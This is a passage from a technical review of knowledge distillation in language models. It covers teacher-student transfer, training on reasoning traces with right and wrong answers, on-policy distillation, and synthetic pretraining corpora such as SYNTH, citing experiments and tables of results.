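It is unclear which quantity Ramesh and colleagues correlated with student-teacher agreement. They call it "student performance", but they use the same label for a quantity that falls as students get larger, which their text describes as the gain from distillation. If the agreement results also use the gain, they show only that students which resembled the teacher more did not gain more, which is a weaker finding than no link between resemblance and accuracy.

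The teacher's own score was also barely related to its students' gains, with an average correlation of −0.01 in mathematics. Its familiarity with the task mattered far more, and students' performance fell by up to 40% when their teachers had not trained on the relevant kind of problem. When the researchers added random noise to the teacher's raw scores for each possible next word, moderate noise lowered students' results by a few points, but heavy noise cut one student's mathematics score from 55.9% to 5.9%. Students can therefore tolerate some random error in a teacher's signal, but the experiment did not test systematic error.

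Specific content may transfer less than general ability. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* identifies 1,955 examples that a teacher had memorised and a model trained without a teacher had not. The student had memorised only 18 of them, although it generalised better than the model trained without a teacher. This student learned from the teacher's probabilities. Earlier work on translation found that students trained on the teacher's sentences usually did inherit what the teacher had memorised.

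The Ramesh experiments trained the mathematics students on mathematics and the commonsense students on commonsense questions. The results therefore cover new datasets within a familiar domain and don't show whether resembling the teacher helps or hurts in other domains.

### How much data, and whose

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, returned to the 2023 question of broad ability with a much larger and better training set, Tulu 3, which contains 939,000 instructions with responses. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on it, then used that model to teach students with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. They also trained matching students directly on the responses, without a teacher. They evaluated all the students on five tests of reasoning, science and instruction-following.

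With 10,000 examples, distillation raised the average score by up to 5 points. The advantage shrank as the data grew, and with the full set the 8-billion-parameter student scored 51.5% with a teacher and 51.6% without. Liu and colleagues suggest that, with enough data, direct training had already given the student most of the teacher's knowledge. That can't be the whole explanation, because the teacher scored 66.4%, about 15 points higher than the student. The Tulu 3 examples may not have drawn out the teacher's extra abilities, or an 8-billion-parameter model may have been too small to acquire them.

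Replacing the teacher with a stronger Llama model, trained on more varied data and with human feedback, raised the student's average by about 4 points. This agrees with the 2023 view that students gain only when the teacher's output contains something they can't get elsewhere, but it also shows that fine-tuning can pass on part of a broad advantage. The 2023 students had less data, weaker base models and only ChatGPT's text to learn from. The 2026 students also had the teacher's probabilities, and for part of their training the teacher scored text the students had written.

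Liu and colleagues then tested how to combine teacher-written and human-written data when the human data is scarce. They chose translation from Assamese to English, dialogue summaries and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Each task had only about 1,000 human-written training examples, and a teacher wrote and answered 100,000 more for each. In the mixed version, the student trained on all the examples at once. In the two-stage version, it trained on the synthetic examples alone, then finished with distillation on the human ones. Each task is scored with a different measure, and higher is better.

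| Student and task | Human data, no teacher | Human data with a teacher | Mixed | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, translation | 68.0 | 69.9 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| 1 billion, summaries | 37.0 | 38.6 | 40.5 | 42.8 |
| 1 billion, science | 26.7 | 38.1 | 70.2 | 70.3 |
| 8 billion, translation | 82.9 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 83.6 |
| 8 billion, summaries | 41.6 | 42.4 | 43.4 | 44.3 |
| 8 billion, science | 78.0 | 77.1 | 85.4 | 85.7 |

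Two-stage training is meant to give the student broad practice on noisy synthetic examples before it trains on the cleaner human ones. It beat mixing the two in every case, but most of the gain came from simply adding the synthetic data. The margin over mixing was 0.1 to 0.3 points on the science questions, which is at most about two questions out of 672, and 0.9 to 2.4 points on summaries. Finishing on human examples may matter more for summaries because those examples define the house style, but the researchers didn't test this.

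These gains resemble those from the narrow question-answer pairs in 2023. The teacher wrote examples for the task the student would be tested on, and large amounts of imperfect text helped a great deal, especially for the smallest model. Nobody measured whether the same students improved or declined on other tasks.

### Classification tasks the students had not trained on

In a small test of that kind, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *EGAD*) trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA students on about 12,500 instructions from Dolly, a dataset written by people. Some students learned from the human responses, some from responses written by a 13-billion-parameter teacher, and some from the teacher's probabilities. The researchers then tested the students, with no further training, on SST-2 (classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative) and BoolQ (answering yes-or-no questions).

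| What the student learned from | SST-2 | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written responses | 74.2% | 62.7% |
| Teacher-written responses | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Teacher's probabilities, standard method | 80.5% | 63.2% |
| Teacher's probabilities, EGAD | 88.1% | 66.8% |
| The teacher itself | 90.9% | 71.6% |

The first two rows come close to the comparison between gold and teacher-written text that the commonsense experiments lacked. The student trained on teacher-written responses scored 10.8 points lower on SST-2 and 1.4 points higher on BoolQ than the student trained on human responses. Zhang and colleagues write that every distillation method beat training on the human responses, but their SST-2 result contradicts this. Elsewhere, they suggest that the student trained on teacher-written text had learned surface patterns. Two datasets with opposite results and no figures for variation between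 runs are not enough to show that teacher-written text generally lowers student performance.

The students that learned from probabilities all beat the human-trained student on both tests. EGAD itself adjusts how much each token counts in training according to the teacher's entropy *H*, which is high when the teacher is unsure of the next word. The weight is

$$w = \begin{cases} \sigma(1-H) & \text{in the first half of training} \\ \sigma(H) & \text{in the second half} \end{cases}$$

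where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the teacher splits its probability 97% to 3% between two words, *H* is about 0.13, and the token's weight is 0.70 at first and 0.53 later. If ten words are equally likely, *H* is 2.3, and the weight goes from 0.21 to 0.91. The student thus practises the easy tokens before the uncertain ones. The method also softens the teacher's probabilities more on uncertain tokens, and has the student match some of the teacher's internal activity there. It needs full access to the teacher.

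Students can perform much worse when the test material differs more from their training data, though the size of the loss depends heavily on the task. Kannangara and Dutta (2026) report in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* that the gap between teacher and student is substantially wider on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. They distilled small students on one dataset per task, using human labels as well as the teacher's probabilities. A student trained to find answers in SQuAD-v2 passages scored 70.6 on that dataset, 39.5 on news articles and 28.2 on Natural Questions. A student trained to judge sentiment fell only from 92.7% on SST-2, its training dataset, to 91.4% on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops.

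The remedy began with GPT-4.1-mini paraphrasing each training example five ways. The student then gave more weight to examples on which the teacher's answer stayed the same across versions. This raised the score on Natural Questions from 28.2 to 52.1. Paraphrases alone achieved 51.9, so almost all of the improvement came from more varied wording. However, the score on SQuAD-v2, the familiar test, fell from 70.6 to 51.4, so a developer who looked only at that test would have rejected the student that did better on unfamiliar text.

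### How much distillation adds to open models

Few developers now try to build a strong model by copying chat answers alone. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo 3 models, says developers use a stronger model's output mainly for an early round of fine-tuning, with around a million prompts and carefully chosen answers. A long process of filtering, further data generation and reinforcement learning follows. He thinks distillation helps most when a model enters a new domain, such as advanced physics problems. This matches the gains from narrow imitation since 2023.

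Lambert believes that distillation contributes less to the final model than it used to, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of the improvement. He also reports that teams building open reasoning models have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model has often worked better. The experiments on rewritten answers suggest that one reason may be that a weaker teacher writes more like the student does.

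The amounts of text have grown greatly since the 2023 experiments. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, estimated that two of the laboratories had gathered 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. That is at least a thousand times the largest set in the 2023 experiments. By comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion tokens. The post judged that this much text could meaningfully improve a model, but did not consider it crucial to the laboratories' results. It described the benefits as "very jagged", with large gains in some abilities, and noted that some teachers unexpectedly make students worse.

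These are an experienced developer's judgements, not findings from controlled tests. Laboratories rarely publish scores for the same model trained without its teacher's data, so outsiders can't separate the effect of distillation from the effects of the base model and reinforcement learning.

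## Transfer from a teacher's reasoning traces

Chat answers are hard to mark, but a program can check the final answer of a mathematics reasoning trace against a key. Developers usually keep only the traces with correct final answers, assuming that students need correct reasoning to learn from. Several groups have tested that assumption by training students on traces that contain mistakes.

### Right answers, wrong answers and human solutions

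*Shape of Thought* used Google's Gemma-2-27B to write 64 solutions to each training problem in four benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school word problems), MBPP (short programming tasks) and Countdown (combining three or four given numbers to reach a target). A program checked the final answers, and the researchers picked one solution with a right answer and one with a wrong answer per problem where they could. They then trained three small base models (models that have only been pretrained) on each of these two sets, and on human-written solutions, which exist for every benchmark except Countdown.

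| Student | Benchmark | Human solutions | Teacher's traces, right answers | Teacher's traces, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | MATH | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| Gemma-2-2B | GSM8K | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-2B | MBPP | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Countdown | – | 36% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MBPP | 40% | 49% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | – | 38% | 21% |
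| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MBPP | 28% | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Countdown | – | 34% | 18% |

Wherever human solutions existed, the students in the table did better when trained on the teacher's traces than on the human solutions, even when every trace ended in a wrong answer. The human solutions did little for Gemma-2-2B on MATH, where it solved 17% of the problems before any training when given four worked examples in its prompt. Qwen gained little on MATH and GSM8K from any of the training sets, probably because it started at 53% and 69%.

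The right and wrong traces came from the same teacher, so comparing them shows the effect of correctness with style held roughly constant. Training on right traces instead of wrong ones raised scores by 4 points on MATH for Gemma-2-2B and lowered them slightly on GSM8K, but raised them by 16 to 20 points on Countdown. A Countdown solution is one exact chain of arithmetic, so a student can learn little from a chain that misses the target.

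Each student answered new problems from the benchmark it had trained on. Of the three tests of generalisation, this one is closest to the training data, so the table doesn't show whether any of the three kinds of trace helps in another subject.

### Wrong answers and wrong reasoning

A wrong final answer does not mean the whole trace is bad. The researchers read ten of Gemma's wrong-answer traces and found only minor problems in six. They also read ten right-answer traces and found four fundamentally flawed. One of the flawed traces counted the ways to choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. At two points it chose one of the three remaining courses when it should have chosen two. Both choices can be made in three ways, so the total of nine was right by luck.

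To control the amount of bad reasoning, the researchers asked Gemma to write thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They mixed these with traces that reached the right answer and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

| Share of flawed traces | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MATH | 23% | 18% | 14% | 12% | 8% |

With a quarter of its traces flawed, the student still matched the one trained on human solutions (17%), but only because the teacher's sound traces gave it a 6-point lead. The flaws removed 5 of those points. Training on flawed traces alone left the student worse than before training, when it solved 12% of problems without worked examples.

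### Closeness to the student's own writing

The researchers attribute the advantage of the teacher's traces mainly to their familiar wording. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B had an average loss per token of 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.57 on the teacher's right-answer traces, which means it typically gave the next token a probability of about 42% in the human text and 57% in the teacher's. A student that assigns low probability to a person's wording has to adjust to that wording as well as to the mathematics.

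They tested this by having Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions without adding detail. Training on the paraphrases raised Gemma-2-2B's MATH score from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%. Gemma-2-9B reached only 34% when trained on the teacher's own correct-answer traces. On MBPP, all three students improved by 5 to 18 points.

These gains support the explanation, though the paraphrases were only slightly more familiar to the student. Their perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for each next token, fell from 4.00 to 3.87. Paraphrasing may also have helped in other ways, such as making the layout of the solutions more regular. Familiarity is also not enough by itself, since the thoroughly flawed traces still did harm even though their starting loss of 0.59 was almost the same as that of the good ones.

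### Errors that stay local and errors that spread

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged traces in more specific ways. Their teacher was Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, which checks its work and backtracks in long traces. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 of the teacher's correct mathematics traces, and on altered versions of them. To test the effect of wrong answers, they used a set of the same size in which every trace ended in a wrong answer.

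| Training traces | Average score on four mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Two-thirds of steps deleted | 53.5% |
| Two-thirds of steps swapped for steps from other traces | 52.0% |

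Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the order and logic of the steps matter much more than what each step contains. Randomising half the digits, which produces lines such as "1 + 1 = 3", lowered the score by only 2 points, but shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit of training. The student trained on shuffled steps still wrote long answers full of reasoning phrases, and more than 92% of them opened with something like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. Training on traces with wrong answers still lowered the score by 3.2 points, about a third of the 9.6 points that training on correct traces had added.

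An earlier experiment with much simpler traces suggests why some errors do so little damage. In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) trained Pythia-410m, a small open model, on step-by-step arithmetic solutions. They generated the solutions with a program so they could control every mistake.

For 27 + 58, the correct trace adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5, carries 1, adds 2, 5 and 1 to get 8, and answers 85. A local error changes a digit after the program has finished, so the trace might read "7 + 8 = 13" but still write 5, carry 1 and answer 85. A compounding error happens during the calculation. If the program carries 0 instead of 1, the next sum is 7 and the answer is 75.

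The model learned addition perfectly even when local errors had corrupted 70% of the digits in every training example. Compounding errors were much more harmful. The model failed on every task when they affected more than half of the newly calculated values, and it stopped reliably learning to find the median of a list when they affected about 30%. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a model can ignore a local error because the earlier steps still indicate the right next one. A compounding error makes every later step unreliable.

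When a teacher's trace ends in a wrong answer, an earlier error has usually carried through to that answer. Such traces do moderate harm, which is still consistent with these results because the error rates differ so much. One mistake in a trace with forty intermediate values is an error rate of 2.5%, and the steps after it may still follow logically from one another.

### Correct traces that made a student worse

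Correct traces can also seriously harm a student model. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as both teacher and student. The model wrote some traces unaided and others with the full correct solution in its prompt. The researchers kept 800 correct traces of each kind and trained a separate copy of the model on each set.

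| Training traces | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.8% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Correct, written unaided | 51.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Correct, written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

In a sample of 100 problems, the teacher's reasoning traces averaged about 13,000 tokens and 183 expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe", when it worked without the solution. When it could see the solution, they averaged about 1,900 tokens and 9 expressions of doubt. A student that imitates the shorter traces learns to commit to one approach early, but it doesn't have the solution that made this safe for the teacher.

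*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, supports the same conclusion. Four models all did worse on AIME 2024 after training on their own traces, generated with expressions of doubt suppressed. The strongest model fell from 50% to 30%.

Li, Cao and colleagues found that removing sentences with words like "wait" lowered scores by only 3.3 points, which seems to contradict this. But they edited finished traces, so the changes of direction could remain without the words that marked them. Traces the teacher wrote with the solution in view had little exploration from the start. They were also much shorter, and Kim and colleagues did not separate the effect of length from that of lost doubt in this test. When they penalised words of doubt directly during reinforcement learning, scores fell, but by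 less.

### What mathematics traces teach in other subjects

The results so far come from students trained and tested in the same subject. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained students only on mathematics but also tested them in other subjects. Their teacher, Qwen3-4B, wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems, and 22,222 of the solutions were right and 25,778 wrong. The table shows average accuracy on MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning), GPQA (science) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

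| Student | No training | Right-answer traces | Wrong-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 17.1% | 23.5% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.4% | 37.3% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.7% | 32.2% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 34.7% | 34.5% |

Training on mathematics traces raised scores in other subjects by 6 to 12 points, and it made almost no difference whether the answers were right. On mathematics benchmarks, students trained on wrong answers gained 94.7% as much as those trained on right ones. The gains in other subjects were uneven. With right-answer traces, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 5.6% to 29.4% in programming but fell from 27.2% to 24.0% in science.

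Yu and colleagues argue that students mainly learn from a teacher's reasoning traces how to break a problem into parts and carry a long argument through with knowledge they already have. In one test, they trained two larger models only on problems that those models could already solve at least seven times out of eight. The models improved about as much as others trained on 3,000 random problems, although they had few new answers to learn. In another test, students trained on wrong solutions got better at the same problems. Qwen3-4B-Base improved from about 13% to 35%, close to the 36% it reached with right solutions. One would expect this if the teacher's mistakes mostly varied between attempts, but not if it had made the same mistake each time.

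They also found that 500 problems with 128 attempts each worked as well as 16,000 problems with 4 attempts each. This may be compatible with Jung and colleagues' finding that varied training problems help. The variety that mattered most in that work was in solution methods, and 500 random competition problems may already require most of the common methods.

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, report that traces with wrong answers are better for transfer. Across five students trained on mathematics traces, those that learned from wrong answers scored an average of 12 points higher on general reasoning, and 4 points higher on tests of planning and medicine, than those that learned from right answers. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of the wrong traces, which stops the student from settling on a few narrow patterns.

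The size of this advantage is doubtful. Both groups tested Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro after mathematics training. Tian and colleagues got 32.7% with right-answer traces and 53.7% with wrong-answer traces, while Yu and colleagues got 50.6% with right-answer traces and 48.7% with wrong-answer traces. The 32.7% is far below the other three scores, so something about that set of right-answer traces may have held the student back.

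It is also unclear how faulty the reasoning was in the traces marked wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the mathematics traces by type of error and put 71% in a category called "Evaluation System". Logical errors made up 5% and miscalculations less than 1%. If "Evaluation System" refers to faults in the marking rather than the reasoning, as the name suggests, most of these traces may have been sound.

Part of any gain outside mathematics may also come from learning to answer in a form the marking program can read. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the student models in *Learning from Mistakes*, scored 0.5% on MMLU-Pro before training, far below what guessing would give.

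Training on reasoning traces can also weaken a student's existing abilities. Li, Cao and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter student on 17,000 traces about mathematics and programming, then tested it on other abilities. Its general knowledge score stayed the same or rose slightly, but its score on school mathematics in several languages fell from 42.3% to about 33%. With a smaller set of traces, its score for following instructions fell from 78.7% to 70.6%. The teacher, QwQ, scored only 19.1% on the multilingual test and 42.5% on instructions, so the student may have become more like its teacher in these areas. The multilingual score also fell, to 33.7%, with traces from another teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

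### Students that were better off without distillation

Many comparisons of teachers leave out the student's score before distillation. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, added it to an experiment that earlier researchers had used to show a capacity gap, meaning that a student may learn less from a teacher far stronger than itself. The students were six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions. On five mathematics benchmarks, most of them did worse after training on a teacher's traces than before, even though every trace ended in the right answer.

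Kajitsuka and colleagues suspect that these students already reasoned well about mathematics, so training on the traces disrupted their reasoning more than it improved it. They therefore moved to 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles and language tasks such as closing a sequence of brackets in the right order. The teachers led the students on these tasks by more than 30 points on average, and distillation helped in most cases. In the comparison of a 14-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion one, it improved students consistently on 11 of the 15 tasks.

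The smallest students did better with the smaller teacher on eight of those 11 tasks. But where the teachers' own scores differed widely, the better teacher's students did at least as well as the other's. The larger teacher's advantage came mainly from supplying more correct traces, rather than better reasoning in each one. These results are again for new questions from the tasks the students had trained on.

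### On-policy distillation

In the experiments above, the student learned from text the teacher wrote. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) compares this to watching a chess grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but come in positions a novice rarely reaches. The analogy illustrates exposure bias, in which the student never practises recovering from its own early mistakes.

On-policy distillation reverses the roles. The student writes a solution, and the teacher scores every token of it, like a coach who grades each of the novice's own moves. If *h*<sub>t</sub> is the question plus the text so far, training minimises

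$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_S}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{KL}\big(P_S(\cdot \mid h_t)\,\|\,P_T(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)\right]$$

where *y* is the student's solution and *T* is its length in tokens. In practice, developers often give each token a score of

$$A_t = \log P_T(y_t \mid h_t) - \log P_S(y_t \mid h_t)$$

and make tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. Suppose the student writes "7 × 8 = 54", having given "54" a probability of 0.4, and the teacher gives it 0.02. The score is −3.0, and the penalty falls on the exact place where the mistake happened. If the student writes "56" with a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.95, the score is +0.64. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give only one mark for the whole solution.

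This avoids part of the quality gap because the teacher adds no sentences to the training text. The student doesn't have to imitate an unfamiliar style or copy facts the teacher invented, and it practises recovering from its own mistakes. The teacher's faults can still reach the student through the scores. If a teacher gives "Cows lay eggs" a probability of 0.10 and the student gives it 0.05, the student earns a positive score whenever it writes that sentence.

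Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, tested how far the effects of on-policy distillation reach by changing one condition at a time, starting with the difficulty of the training problems. One student trained on 25,000 problems that its teacher had solved in all four attempts, another on problems that the teacher had never solved, and a third on a random selection. All three reached nearly the same accuracy with every pair of teacher and student. A teacher can apparently tell good steps from bad ones even in problems it cannot solve.

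They next trained students on short problems in English and tested them on problems in Chinese and on long problems made by chaining several short ones together. Scores rose on both, but the size of the gain depended on whether the teacher and student shared an origin, meaning that developers built both from the same base model. For example, the teacher might be a version of the student with extra reinforcement learning. Students nearly matched teachers that shared their origin. A 14-billion-parameter teacher of different origin was more accurate than a 7-billion-parameter teacher of the same origin, but its student was much weaker and barely improved on the long problems.

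The same difference appeared in transfer between subjects. With a teacher of the same origin, students trained only on mathematics questions approached the teacher's level in programming, and students trained on programming or science questions improved at mathematics. With a teacher of different origin, students scored clearly higher in programming when trained on programming questions than when trained on mathematics questions.

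Li, Kong and colleagues measured how often teacher and student agreed on the 16 most likely next tokens. Agreement rose during training for pairs of the same origin, and stayed flat or fell for other pairs. They conclude that a related teacher changes the student's behaviour as a whole, while an unrelated one changes it mainly on the kind of text used in training. The second, less favourable case applies to developers who distil a large model into a small one from another family.

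### What the scores still pass on

Broad transfer passes on a teacher's weaknesses as well as its strengths. One teacher in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, JustRL-1.5B, was good at mathematics but worse at science than the student it taught. The student's science score fell below its starting point, whether the training questions were about science or mathematics. A developer who used this teacher only for mathematics, and tested only mathematics, would have missed the drop in science.

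Giving each subject its own teacher did not stop a teacher's weaknesses from spreading to other subjects. The researchers combined JustRL with Nemotron-1.5B, which was much better than JustRL at science and following instructions but weaker at mathematics. JustRL scored the student's answers to mathematics questions and Nemotron scored the rest. As JustRL's share of the questions grew, the student's results in science, programming and instruction-following all fell towards JustRL's level. When the teachers swapped subjects, the same three results rose as Nemotron's share grew, even though Nemotron now scored only mathematics.

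In another case, more mathematics training from the mathematics teacher made the student worse at mathematics. That teacher had a different origin from the student. A second teacher, assigned to science and instructions, shared the student's origin and was also very good at mathematics. Each question added for the mathematics teacher meant one fewer for the second teacher, which had been doing most of the teaching in both subjects.

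A teacher also passes on habits that its developers never meant to teach. *Composing What Each Teacher Learned* (2026) finds that the preferences of a teacher's base model can influence the student more strongly than what the teacher gained from its special training. It proposes transferring only the change that this training produced. Suppose the teacher's base model gave a word a raw score of 2.0, the trained teacher gives it 2.5, and the student starts at 4.0. Ordinary distillation pulls the student down to 2.5, even though training raised the teacher's score. Transferring the change adds 0.5 to the student's score, for a target of 4.5. With three teachers scoring the same text, this method beat ordinary distillation by 4.1 points in mathematics, but with two teachers it only matched ordinary distillation.

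Kim and colleagues tested an on-policy version of their experiment, in which the student wrote its own text and the teacher scored it with the correct solution in its prompt. The student's score on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while reinforcement learning without a teacher raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. Training on its own text therefore did not protect the student from the confidence the teacher gained by seeing the solution. The drop was smaller when the teacher saw only the short final solution, without the reasoning behind it.

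Earlier researchers had found that the same method improved scores in chemistry. Kim and colleagues trace the difference to how much the test resembled the training. The chemistry set had 2,400 questions of only six main types, and the test used the same types. The mathematics training covered about 14,000 different problems, and the tests came from other sources. When the researchers cut the mathematics training to 128 problems or fewer, the student quickly did well on those problems, and its answers were up to eight times shorter. But the fewer problems it trained on, the worse it did on contest problems it had not seen.

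*Beyond Imitation* (2026) found a similar split when it trained Qwen models in one domain and tested them in others. Reinforcement learning transferred well, while on-policy self-distillation tended to tie the student to the phrasing of the training domain. A modified version of self-distillation applied the teacher's scores only from the point where the student's reasoning went wrong. It beat the standard version on average across the other domains, for all five training sets and both model sizes.

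## Transfer when the student is pretrained on synthetic text

The students that learned from reasoning traces had already been pretrained on a huge amount of human-written text. If a teacher left out goats, its student might still have learned about them from the web. A student pretrained on synthetic text gets most of its knowledge from the teacher's text, so a false statement or a missing subject there can affect every later task.

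Microsoft's Phi models made pretraining on synthetic text well known. In 2023, Phi-1.5 matched the scores of much larger models after training mostly on model-written, textbook-style text. Hugging Face then released Cosmopedia, an open version of the recipe. Later Phi models brought back web data, and Phi-4's developers acknowledged that synthetic textbooks give limited factual grounding.

### Textbooks and rewritten web pages

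Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models to compare synthetic and human text at equal token counts. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in clear, Wikipedia-like English; questions and answers based on web pages; and new textbook chapters on topics taken from the web. The researchers measured how well each student predicted text from 14 other domains.

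Students trained only on rewritten pages did about as well as students trained on ordinary web pages, while those trained only on textbooks did notably worse. Students trained on one-third textbooks and two-thirds web text overtook those trained on web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but students trained on two-thirds textbooks stayed behind. For rewritten pages, the best share was usually about 30%. Kang and colleagues find that the textbook results fit the pattern predicted by research on model collapse, but the results for rewritten pages do not.

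A rewritten page keeps the facts and subject a person chose, while a new chapter takes its facts from the model's memory. This could explain why the textbooks did worse, but so could their narrower style. The test can't separate these causes because it measures how well students predict other people's text, not whether they get facts right.

Llama models with 8 billion parameters rewrote pages better than models with 3 billion, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one. This makes sense if the source page supplies the facts, since the larger model's extra knowledge is then of little use.

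### The SYNTH recipe

*It's All Training* extends this idea to a whole corpus. SYNTH contains almost 80 billion tokens, which its developers, led by the company Pleias, derived from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The main part of the recipe has five steps:

1. The developers choose source passages. About 50,000 of the articles come from a list of important subjects that Wikipedia's volunteers maintain, and the others cover law, medicine and chemistry.
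2. A model that the developers fine-tuned for the job reads a passage and writes a question about it. This is back-translation, because the source of the answer exists before the question does. The model does this a hundred times per passage, with random settings for difficulty, language and type of reader.
3. A search program finds the most similar passage elsewhere in the collection.
4. A second fine-tuned model reads the question and both passages, then writes a reasoning trace and an answer. Special symbols in the trace mark claims as certain or uncertain.
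5. The student trains on the question, trace and answer without the passages, so it has to store the facts itself.

For example, a passage might say that a cow's stomach has four compartments. The first model could ask how many compartments there are, and the second could mark "four" as certain and answer. Another question might ask why cows have two stomachs, and the right response would correct the mistake. A fifth of SYNTH's questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, so that the student does not learn to answer every question.

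SYNTH also includes arithmetic, editing, creative writing and questions that the student answers from supplied passages.

### How grounding differs from filtering

A filter, such as West and colleagues' critic, screens statements after the teacher has written them. Grounded generation acts earlier by adding a source document *d* to the prompt, so the teacher samples statements from *P*<sub>T</sub>(*k* | *q*, *d*) instead of *P*<sub>T</sub>(*k* | *q*).

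Suppose a teacher model working from memory gives the right dose of a rare drug 2% of the time. A filter has to reject 49 out of 50 answers, and it needs the right dose to check them against. A teacher that reads the dose in a reference work might give it correctly 95% of the time without a filter. Using reference works also makes gaps easier to find, because developers can check the list of sources for missing subjects.

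Grounding synthetic text in source articles can't supply facts that the articles lack. The SYNTH developers say their articles strictly limit what the student can know, and their models scored much lower than a similar-sized Qwen model on tests where broad web knowledge helps. They added the articles on law, medicine and chemistry after early tests exposed gaps, so subjects that no benchmark covers may still be missing. They also note that the selection of articles reflects the interests of English-speaking Wikipedia contributors.

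A source passage doesn't guarantee that everything the teacher writes is correct. The facts in a reasoning trace may come from the passage, but the teacher supplies the steps between them. The teacher can also add claims that the passage doesn't support, or repeat an error that it contains. SYNTH scored well when its developers had two other models rate its quality, but those models judged traits such as educational value and did not compare answers with their sources.

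Developers can add sources to raise the limit on a student's performance. The SYNTH team fine-tuned its 600-million-parameter model on synthetic text generated from telecommunications standards and related Wikipedia articles. The model's accuracy on a telecommunications test rose from 41.6% to 56.7%.

### Factual precision inside and outside the sources

To test factual precision, the SYNTH team asked each model "What do you know about ...?" for 500 subjects from the source articles. Another model split the replies into single facts and compared each with the Wikipedia article. Precision is the share of supported facts among those the article either supported or contradicted. The last column also counts facts the article neither supported nor contradicted.

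| Model | Training tokens | Precision | Supported share of all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH student, 0.6 billion parameters | 158 billion | 79.3% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | about 36 trillion | 65.7% | 31.6% |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion parameters | about 5 trillion | 77.4% | 29.5% |
| SYNTH student, 13 billion parameters (1 billion active) | 50 billion | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| OLMoE, 7 billion parameters (1 billion active) | about 5.1 trillion | 82.6% | 33.4% |

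The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The paper says its models had the best precision in every size group, but the larger SYNTH student was slightly less precise than OLMoE. The SYNTH students had a clearly higher supported share and were trained on far less text. But the test covered only subjects from articles that SYNTH had turned into questions many times.

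The researchers then asked the models about 600 subjects from good-quality Wikipedia articles outside the source collection. The larger SYNTH student declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 20% for subjects in the sources. When it answered, its precision fell from 82% to 62%. OLMoE, which had trained on web text, declined only 7% of the time and kept a precision of 81%.

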